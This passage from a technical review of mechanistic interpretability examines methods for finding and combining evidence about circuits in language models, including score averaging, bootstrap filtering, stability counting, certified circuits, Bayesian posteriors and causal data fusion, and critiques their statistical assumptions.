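Mondorf and colleagues also used EAP-IG scores to initialize Edge Pruning, the slower method that learns which edges to keep. They converted the sizes of the scores into starting values for the masks, then trained the masks for 1,000 steps. Their final entry averaged the scores from all four methods. The table gives results on the private test set, with CPR (task performance, higher is better) first in each cell and CMD (distance from the full model, lower is better) second.

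| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

Averaging all four methods raised the CPR in every case, by 0.54, 0.15 and 0.04. Averaging the three gradient methods lowered the CPR on the multiple-choice task from 1.15 to 0.79, although Mondorf and colleagues describe the gains from doing so as consistent. None of the combinations had a better average CMD than EAP-IG alone. This may be partly because the researchers chose the Edge Pruning settings that minimised CMD minus CPR. The CPR varies over a much wider range, so it would have influenced the choice much more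 than the CMD.

The three gradient methods are also far from independent. They all estimate the effect of patching an edge using gradients from the same network, so they can share errors that averaging won't remove. Mondorf and colleagues also tried a less similar method, which gives each edge a share of its target's input, but left it out because it performed clearly worse than EAP-IG. Unlike an equal average, the log-odds rule could still use a weak source by giving it a small weight. The researchers suggest trying weights that adapt to the methods.

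Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, looked for edges whose scores were consistent across samples. They calculated EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap resamples of the data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible average scores had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, so it was unclear whether they helped or hurt the right answer. The researchers kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely beyond a fixed threshold.

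The interval is narrower than it should be. It is the average plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of resamples and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the edge's score across them. In a bootstrap, $\sigma$ is an estimate of the standard error, so dividing by $\sqrt{\tau}$ shrinks the interval as the researcher adds resamples, even though the data haven't changed. If an edge has an average of 0.10 and a $\sigma$ of 0.10, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30 and includes zero. With ten resamples, the narrower interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, so the edge passes a threshold of zero. An edge with no average effect would pass that threshold roughly half of the time instead of 5%.

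Even this lenient filter changed the results considerably. These are the validation scores before and after adding it to the standard selection method:

| Task and model | CPR: before | CPR: after | CMD: before | CMD: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
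| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter raised the CPR in all six cases but made the CMD worse in four, especially in the smaller models. One possible reason is that filtered circuits can't grow to include the whole network, so even the largest ones may not match the full model. On IOI in Gemma-2, the CPR is above 5 even without the filter, so the circuits favour the right name far more strongly than the model does.

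For the test set, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a program that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This raised the CPR in four of the six cases and lowered it in two. The program was much better than the standard method at maximising the total score, but its circuits were only slightly more faithful. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores don't match the edges' true importance, in which case a better way of choosing edges can't make up for errors in the scores.

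### Counting how often an edge survives

Other researchers use the share of analyses that include an edge as a measure of confidence. In CIRCUS, the analyses differ only in their pruning settings. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts from an attribution graph for one prompt and proceeds as follows:

1. Prune the graph $B$ times, each time with different thresholds for nodes and edges.
2. Calculate each edge's stability, $s(e)$, which is the share of the $B$ pruned graphs that contain it.
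3. Call an edge core if it appears in every graph, contingent if it appears in at least half but not all, and noise if it appears in fewer than half.

An edge that survives six of nine settings has a stability of 0.67 and counts as contingent. The core edges form the consensus circuit.

The settings must be chosen so that no single one is always the strictest. If each pruned graph contains the next smaller one, the consensus is the smallest graph, and the other settings add nothing. Parekh avoids this by pairing a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and vice versa. With nine such settings, the consensus matched one of the pruned graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

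The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least one setting. Parekh reports that it retained 81% of the graph's influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama, and did better than an equal number of random edges from the larger set on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts. Parekh defines retained influence as the kept edges' share of the total absolute edge weight, so a random fortieth of the edges should retain only a few percent and almost never match the consensus. Yet the random edges did at least as well on 13 of the Gemma prompts. The calculation probably differed from the published definition, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

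The patching experiment gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with their values from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Patching every node that survived at least one setting gave 34.2. The consensus therefore contains many nodes that affect the answer, but the experiment did not test the connections between them.

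For edges, the rank correlation between stability and the estimated effect of ablation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean that the more stable edge always had the larger effect. The analysis used only three settings, so every edge had one of three stability values, and the resulting ties may have lowered the correlation. Even so, stability poorly predicted the effect of removing an edge.

CIRCUS pools graphs pruned under different settings, but they all come from one source: the same attribution graph, with the same transcoder and frozen attention. If the transcoder creates a strong edge that the real network doesn't have, the edge can survive every setting and get a stability score of 1. Stability also partly repeats information already in the graph. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one.

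Stability is not a posterior probability either, as Parekh acknowledges. An edge that survives six of nine settings scores 0.67. If the analyst adds nine stricter settings and the edge survives none of them, its score falls to 0.33 and its label changes from contingent to noise, even though the evidence about the network has not changed.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search method on many random subsets of a dataset, leaving out each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and counts how often the search selects each neuron or edge. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the subsets, and as outside the circuit if the search rejects it in more than a fraction $\tau$. Otherwise, the method makes no decision and leaves the component out of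 the circuit.

The guarantee covers any dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The default settings for image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, give a ratio of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Covering five edits at the same $\tau$ would require leaving out about 89% of the examples each time, which can hurt the search if the dataset is small.

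A random subset leaves out all $r$ edited examples with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and then the edits can't affect the search. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. The formula limits this change to $\tau - 0.5$, so a component whose share starts above $\tau$ stays above one half.

The formula guarantees that the majority vote won't change, with a confidence of 99.9% in these experiments to allow for the limited number of subsets. Anani and colleagues state the guarantee more strongly, as an unchanged decision, but the decision can change. Suppose the search selects an edge in 96% of the subsets, and a researcher adds one example that makes the search drop the edge whenever the example is present. With $p_{\text{del}}$ at 0.6, the edge's share falls to 0.6 × 96%, or 57.6%. The search still selects the edge in most subsets,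 but the share no longer reaches the 95% needed for certification.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the circuit is correct, since a search that returned the same ten edges for every dataset would get a perfect certificate. It also doesn't cover changes to the ablation, the output measure or other settings, or a new dataset that differs by more than $r$ examples. The votes, which Anani and colleagues call "posterior mass", are frequencies across random subsets, not probabilities that a component belongs to the circuit.

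In practice, certification made circuits smaller. For GPT-2 small, the table shows the share of edges at which each method's circuits reached their highest accuracy, which was 100% in every case:

| Task | EAP-IG | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% |
| Harder version of IOI | 20% | 12.5% |
| Completing a year range | 4% | 1% |

The researchers chose the certification settings separately for each task and reported the best, which favours their method. The certified IOI circuit still has roughly 4,000 edges.

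The improvements on images look larger. In the ResNet-101 network, certified circuits scored 95% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full model. On photographs chosen to be difficult, they scored 94%, compared with 60% and 7%. But each circuit was built for one class, such as crocodiles, and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The high scores may therefore partly reflect a bias towards one answer. The tests also set everything outside the circuit to zero, the type of ablation that Geng and colleagues found least reliable for ranking circuits.

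### A posterior over circuits

None of these methods applies the log-odds rule to activation, weight and intervention data. A literature search found no method that computes a posterior over circuits from all three.

Such a posterior would give a probability to each candidate circuit. If $A$, $W$ and $I$ are the activation, weight and intervention data, and the three are independent once the circuit $C$ is known, then

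$$P(C \mid A, W, I) \propto P(C)\, P(A \mid C)\, P(W \mid C)\, P(I \mid C)$$

To combine sources by probability, a researcher would need a prior over circuits and a model of how probable each kind of data would be under any candidate circuit. The result would be a probability distribution over whole circuits, which contains more information than a separate probability for each edge. For example, the evidence might show that a circuit contains exactly one of two edges, without favoring either. Each edge then has a probability of 50%. Each would also have a probability of 50% if the circuit were equally likely to contain both edges or neither, but the possible circuits would be different.

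The closest proposals each address part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely repeating circuit searches on bootstrap resamples and reporting how much the circuits vary. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives uncertainty measures for claims based on interventions. These measures remain valid even if researchers check their results repeatedly and use them to decide what to test next, as they often do when searching for circuits. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025) scores a given circuit by how consistently its parts fit together.

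## Where probabilistic combination fails

A posterior over circuits would be useful, but multiplying the evidence from different sources gives the right answer only under certain conditions. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. The sources estimate the same quantity.
2. Once the true circuit is fixed, the sources err independently.
3. Researchers can measure each source's reliability on cases with known answers.
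4. The true circuit is among the candidates.
5. The mechanism stays the same when researchers probe it.

If all five hold, a researcher should use the log-odds rule, and averaging scores is a rough substitute for it. Bayes' theorem is valid whether or not they hold, so any dispute is about the probabilities that go into it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a position paper cited here as *Position* (2026), argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It audits ten papers, including the original IOI and ACDC studies.

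### What the sources measure

The yeast studies come close to satisfying the first premise, because whether two proteins belong to the same complex is a physical fact and every clue was evidence about it. Brain data are more mixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Decoding shows where the information is available, while predicting behaviour comes closer to showing where the brain uses it.

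In trained networks, averaging the results of noising and denoising can erase the difference between opposite mechanisms. For each input of an OR gate, noising shows an effect of 0 and denoising shows an effect of 1. An AND gate has the reverse pattern, so the average is 0.5 for both gates.

Before averaging scores from different methods, Mondorf and colleagues assumed that those from the three gradient methods were comparable, because all three approximate the effect of patching an edge. Edge Pruning's masks don't show whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer, so the researchers added a sign to each mask. The signs make the masks easier to average with the gradient scores, but a gradient score still estimates the effect of patching one edge, whereas a mask reflects how much the edge matters alongside the other edges that the search keeps.

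A defender of probabilistic combination can reply that a result doesn't have to be an estimate of whether an edge belongs to the circuit. The log-odds rule requires only that the result be more or less likely if the edge belongs than if it doesn't. For example, whether a yeast cell needs both of two proteins to survive is evidence about whether they share a complex, even though it isn't an estimate of that.

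This reply works for yeast because the question is defined independently of the evidence, but "belongs to the circuit" has no such definition. If it means that patching the edge alone hurts the model's performance, the inputs of an OR gate don't belong. If it means that the edge can produce the behaviour, they do. A researcher could choose one definition and treat every other measurement as evidence, but the posterior would then be meaningful only for that definition.

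### Shared errors

A follow-up to the yeast study found little dependence among its clues, which is plausible because they came from different kinds of laboratory measurement. Gradient scores have much more in common. They all multiply the same change in activation by a slope of the output measure, and the four versions that Méloux and colleagues compared differ only in where they take the slope:

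| Method | Where it takes the slope |
|---|---|
| EAP | At the clean input |
| Clean-corrupted | At the clean and corrupt inputs |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | At several points between the two inputs |
| EAP-IG (activations) | At several points between the clean and corrupt activations |

If a component has the same activation on the clean and corrupt inputs, every method gives it a score of zero, including exact patching. This happens to a component that signals a repeated name when the corrupt IOI sentence also repeats a name. The component would then appear unimportant under all five methods, but only because they all used the same corrupt input. The output measure can cause the same problem, since every method that uses the logit difference will miss a component that raises the logits of both names equally.

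Shared errors can make agreement among methods worse evidence than a single result. In the earlier example, each method selected half of the 320 true edges and 5% of the 31,680 false ones. Suppose the methods find true edges independently but make mostly the same mistakes, so that all three select the same 4% of the false edges. All three would then select 40 true edges and about 1,270 false ones. Only 3% of the edges selected by all three would be true, compared with 9% of those selected by any one method. If the errors were independent, 91% of the edges selected by all three would be true.

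No one has measured how much of the error these methods share, but they don't agree automatically. Méloux and colleagues ran all four on the year-range task in the instruction-trained Llama model, with the same data, ablation and rule for combining scores. The circuits' overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.10 to 0.57, although all four had an error of about 0.2. An edge selected by all four has therefore passed a real test, but the test shows only that the result doesn't depend on where the method takes the slope. It can't reveal a mistake caused by the corrupt input or the output measure.

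Using a different type of method helps only if it doesn't inherit the same errors. Mondorf and colleagues initialized Edge Pruning with EAP-IG scores, and in both Qwen-2.5 experiments they also took the sign of each edge from EAP-IG. If EAP-IG had the wrong sign for an edge, at least two of the four scores in their final average were wrong.

The results also suggest that averaging was not the main reason for the improvement. Mean CPR on the private test set was 1.59 both for EAP-IG alone and for the average of the three gradient methods, 1.75 for Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG, and 1.83 for the average of all four methods. Two thirds of the gain from 1.59 to 1.83 was therefore present before any averaging.

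A statistician can allow for shared errors. If $n$ methods have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

When the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates lowers the typical error by 7%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Averaging a hundred such methods would lower it by only about 10%. Researchers have to know the correlation to account for it, and estimating it requires cases with known answers.

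Another safeguard is to compare the methods with a source that is unlikely to share their errors. In a pilot study, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used several language models to classify 186 claims from interpretability papers by the kind of causal evidence they require. The models had probably learned from many of the same papers, so the study treats their agreement as a check on consistency, not as proof that they were right. For comparison, people also judged about 25 of the claims.

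### Calibration without an answer key

The yeast researchers measured the reliability of each clue against 8,250 known positive pairs. Brain researchers seldom have a comparable set of known mechanisms, because anatomy can show that two cells connect without showing which behaviour the connection serves. In trained networks, researchers can use circuits they have planted themselves, but these lack much of the redundancy of ordinary networks. The published circuits for ordinary networks are also doubtful standards, since the IOI and year-range circuits both contain edges that seem unnecessary.

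Small calibration errors compound when a researcher multiplies likelihood ratios from several methods. Suppose a method selects 50% of true edges and 5% of others in planted networks, but 20% of true edges and 5% of others in an ordinary network. Its likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4. Three independent methods with this problem would have a combined ratio of 64 instead of 1,000. With a prior of 1%, an edge that all three select would have a 39% probability of being true, not 91%.

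The best response is to calibrate the methods on the network under study. A researcher could patch 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges exactly, then check how often the approximate scores were right. With 100 inputs, this would take about 200,000 runs, instead of 6.4 million for all the edges. But if 1% of edges belong to the circuit, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them. If a method found five of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. Testing more of the high-scoring edges, and correcting for their overrepresentation, would make better use of the runs.

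This measures how well a low-compute score predicts exact patching, which is valuable but doesn't show whether a method finds the circuit. If patching misses a backup edge, the answer key will wrongly count that edge as unimportant, and a method that correctly finds it will score lower.

### When no candidate is right

The true circuit may not be among the candidates even if a researcher considers every subset of the network's edges, because those subsets depend on how the researcher has divided the network into components. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. Heads can respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend across layers. If so, no set of heads and edges would describe the mechanism exactly.

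Cells are somewhat easier because proteins are physically separate objects, but brains have much the same problem as networks. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for a task and could still decode information about the task from the rest of the population. A map made only of selective neurons would have missed that information.

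Researchers can also overlook the right algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. People might solve this by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so a list of plausible algorithms written beforehand could easily have left it out.

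The log-odds rule can give near-certainty to a wrong candidate if every alternative is worse. Suppose candidate A predicts that patching an edge will change the answer on 90% of inputs, and candidate B predicts 10%. The network actually uses the edge on only some inputs, and patching changes the answer on 60 out of 100. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.9^{60} \times 0.1^{40}}{0.1^{60} \times 0.9^{40}} = 9^{20} \approx 10^{19}$$

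If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A is now almost certain, even though its prediction was wrong by 30 percentage points.

Every scientific model is an approximation, and A is the better of the two, but the ratio doesn't measure how well A fits. Comparing A's prediction with the data would reveal the poor fit immediately, so any posterior over circuits should come with such a check. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians develop a measure of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, similar to R² in regression. This would show when even the best candidate explains little.

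### The preference for small circuits

A posterior also needs a prior, and researchers usually favour small circuits. If each component independently has a prior probability $p$ of belonging to the circuit, then

$$P(C) \propto \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components. With $p$ at 1%, each additional component makes a circuit 99 times less likely before any data.

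A prior that favours smaller circuits can settle questions that the data leave open. Suppose a network uses two redundant units, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, and the only data come from faithfulness tests. A circuit with only one of the units fits these data as well as a circuit with both. If the prior weights are 99 for each single-unit circuit and 1 for the pair, the posterior probability that the circuit contains both units is 1 in 199, or about 0.5%. This low probability comes entirely from the prior, and repeating the same tests would never raise it.

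The prior may therefore reflect what the analyst would like to find. Méloux and colleagues describe sparsity as a preference for simple, concise circuits. Mondorf and colleagues, in their Edge Pruning experiments, considered targets of removing 97.5%, 99% and 105% of edges. The last is impossible and presumably keeps up the pressure to remove edges. They chose the target by benchmark score, which is sensible for a competition but doesn't estimate how many edges a behaviour uses.

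A sparse prior is still reasonable. With a 50% prior, a single likelihood ratio of 10 would give every selected edge a 91% probability of being true, but only 9% of those edges are true in the earlier example. The prior has to reflect how rare true edges are, or most accepted edges will be false. Some evidence suggests that they are rare, since circuits with less than 0.04% of CodeLlama's edges came close to the full model's accuracy. But the search rewarded small circuits, and the smallest circuit that can do a task may omit edges that the network normally uses.

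Small circuits are also easier to read and test, which is a good reason to publish one but not to believe that the mechanism is small. Researchers can keep the choice of what to publish from affecting their estimates by estimating $p$ from a sample of exactly patched edges, calculating the posterior, and only then deciding how many edges to show. They should also show readers how much the posterior depends on the prior. An edge with a combined likelihood ratio of 100 has a probability of 9% if $p$ is 0.1%, 50% if $p$ is 1%, and 84% if $p$ is 5%.

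### Mechanisms that respond to the test

The direction of a causal connection can depend on the conditions. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) gives the example of a car whose engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill and whose wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. A single arrow between engine and wheels would be wrong for one of these conditions.

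Intervening on a circuit can change the conditions of the experiment. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing a brain region that zebra finches use for singing disrupts the song at once, while birds with permanent damage to the region eventually recover. Sudden silencing exaggerates the region's contribution because it also disturbs circuits downstream. When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2, however, self-repair makes these heads look less important than they are. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to every intervention.

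Ablation is easier to control in a neural network than in a brain. It doesn't change the weights, so a researcher can undo it exactly, repeat it on the same input, or freeze later components to stop them from reacting. A defender of probabilistic combination can also argue that the network, including its backup components, is one fixed function, so its mechanism never changes.

The premise therefore holds for the network as a whole, but not for a calculation that treats edges separately. An edge's effect depends on which other components the researcher has ablated, so no single number measures it correctly in every experiment. The likelihood has to describe how a whole circuit, including any backup components, would respond to each intervention. Researchers can't calculate this for every possible set of edges, so they would have to limit their search to a small number of candidate circuits.

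### Proposing edges and confirming them

The strongest defence of combining sources is practical. Patching every edge exactly in a model such as CodeLlama would take hundreds of millions of runs even with 100 inputs, while gradient scores need little compute. Someone who refused to use gradient scores until all five premises held would learn very little about large models.

Scores that take little compute are still useful for deciding what to test, even if they are uncalibrated and their errors are correlated with those of other methods, because a later experiment can reject bad candidates. Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG in roughly this way when they started Edge Pruning from its scores. Parekh likewise used pruned graphs to select nodes, then tested those nodes by patching them in the model.

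Once a researcher has precisely measured the effect of patching an edge, a fast estimate of that effect adds almost no evidence, so counting it as confirmation is a mistake. Suppose the estimate gives the edge a likelihood ratio of 10, and exact patching on new inputs gives it a ratio of 50. The combined ratio should stay at 50, which raises a prior of 1% to 34%. Multiplying the two ratios gives 500, which wrongly raises the probability to 83%.

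The confirming experiment also needs new inputs. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges had any effect, and a researcher kept those whose average score was at least three standard errors above zero. About 43 edges would pass by chance, and all of them would pass again on the same inputs. Only about two would pass a 5% test on new inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* raises this concern about searches that scan many candidates and revise their hypotheses along the way, and notes that transcoders increase the number of hypotheses to check.

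A score that takes little compute can also miss important edges, and patching only the edges it selects will never reveal this. If the score selects 3,000 edges, the researcher should also patch some of the other 29,000. Even if 300 randomly chosen edges from that group all turn out to be unimportant, up to about 1% of the rest could still matter. That is about 290 edges, nearly as many as in the 320-edge circuit used as an example above.

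### Keeping the measurements separate

Instead of asking each source for a vote on an edge, a researcher can ask what a proposed mechanism predicts for each measurement. Ordinary averaging assumes that every result is an estimate of one number:

$$d_i = \theta + e_i$$

where $d_i$ is the result from source $i$ and $e_i$ is its error. The alternative gives each source its own estimand:

$$d_i = \theta_i(M) + e_i$$

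where $\theta_i(M)$ is what source $i$ would measure without error if mechanism $M$ were correct. An OR gate and an AND gate predict opposite results under noising and denoising, so the disagreement that averaging erased now identifies the gate.

Disagreement between experiments can be a reason to look for redundancy. Hu and colleagues give an example from the mouse brain. While mice waited to make a movement, neural activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced both halves, the pattern didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Together, the results suggest that either half can maintain the movement plan and help restore the other, which averaging the results would have hidden.

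Researchers have tried parts of this approach on trained networks. They have combined noising with denoising to find both branches of an OR gate, and have ablated heads together to find backup heads. These methods use only interventions. Disagreement doesn't always mean redundancy, because a gradient can differ from an ablation when it approximates the ablation's effect poorly, so a researcher still has to test the suspected components together.

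### Causal data fusion

Other fields have worked out when researchers can combine data collected in different ways. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, describe each dataset by its population, how it was sampled, and whether it is observational or experimental. They criticise the usual practice of averaging studies because it tends to blur these differences instead of using them.

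Their method starts with a causal diagram and a question, then tries to rewrite the question in terms of the available data. For example, researchers can't directly set people's cholesterol levels to study the effect on heart disease, but they may be able to assign diets at random. If diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, and certain other conditions hold, the diet experiment can answer the cholesterol question. When the rewriting fails, collecting more of the same kinds of data can't answer the question under the diagram's assumptions.

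A simple version could help with circuits. Suppose patching an edge has an effect of 2 on sentences from one template and 0 on sentences from another. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average is 1. If 90% of the sentences that interest the researcher come from the first template, the relevant average is

$$\sum_z \text{effect}(z)\, P^*(z) = 2 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 1.8$$

where $z$ is the template and $P^*(z)$ is its share of those sentences. This is valid if the mix of templates is the only relevant difference between the two sets of sentences.

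The main obstacle is the causal diagram, whose missing arrows encode assumptions about what can't directly affect what. A transformer's wiring is fully known, but nearly every component connects to every later one, so few arrows are missing. It would help to assume that most connections don't matter for the behaviour, but researchers run a circuit search to establish that in the first place. They can also overwrite any activation directly, so they need indirect methods less than doctors studying cholesterol do.

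Mooij and colleagues don't need a complete diagram at the start. They pool all the data and add variables that record the conditions of each measurement, such as which intervention the researchers used. In a medical trial, for example, one group takes the drug and the other takes a placebo. The drug's effect can't be seen in either group alone, only in the pooled data with a column that records who took what.

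For a network, the extra columns could record which components the researcher ablated. If two units are redundant, the output is 1 when either is intact and 0 when both are ablated. With equal numbers of all four combinations of intact and ablated units, the average output is 1 when the first unit is intact and 0.5 when it is ablated, so the pooled data show its effect. Without the joint ablations, the output is always 1, so the pooled data show no effect of either unit.

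Methods that look for independence usually assume that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so, not because two effects happen to cancel. Statisticians call this assumption faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit. A backup that exactly compensates for an ablation breaks the assumption, and the lack of random disturbance in a network can also break it. Mooij and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and protein measurements from cells, not on trained networks.

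A closely related proposal for networks is still at an early stage. *High-Dimensional Statistics* says that Bayesian structure learning, which gives probabilities to possible graphs, "could be adapted" to activation and ablation data. Méloux and colleagues also leave this to future work, but suggest using the circuits from their bootstrap resamples as a first approximation to a posterior. Those circuits show how much the answer varies with the sample of inputs, but not the uncertainty from a gradient error that recurs in every sample or from a poor choice of components.

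### Matching evidence to the claim

Hu and colleagues propose a different way of organising the evidence. They have five principles, plus a starting principle that every inference depends on how researchers made the measurement. Each concerns a separate question:

| Principle | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the result depend on how researchers measured it? | The same test with another corrupt input or output measure |
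| 1 | Is a neuron, feature, head or circuit the right unit? | Results at finer and coarser levels |
| 2 | Does the network use the information? | Changing the information and checking later components |
| 3 | What does the component do? | An intervention for which rival accounts predict different results |
| 4 | How do the components depend on one another? | Interventions on several components or on the paths between them |
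| 5 | What stays the same in other conditions or networks? | Comparisons across tasks, training runs and model sizes |

On this view, a successful probe and a successful ablation support different claims, and neither shows what the component does. Researchers don't have to answer the questions in order, and they may need to reconsider their choice of unit after answering the last one.

Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can find different features but reproducible subspaces. Counting how often each feature appears would make the representation look unstable and miss the shared structure that comparing the subspaces would reveal.

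The framework is sensible but incomplete. Hu and colleagues draw on earlier studies of brains and networks, and report no experiments testing whether following the principles leads to better circuits. The framework also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, or what to do when two good experiments on the same question disagree.

Probability is still useful when experiments estimate the same quantity with independent sampling errors. Suppose two patching experiments use the same ablation and output measure on separate random samples from the same population of sentences. One estimates an edge's effect at 1.0 and the other at 1.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A researcher can average the two estimates to get 1.2, with a standard error of 0.14.
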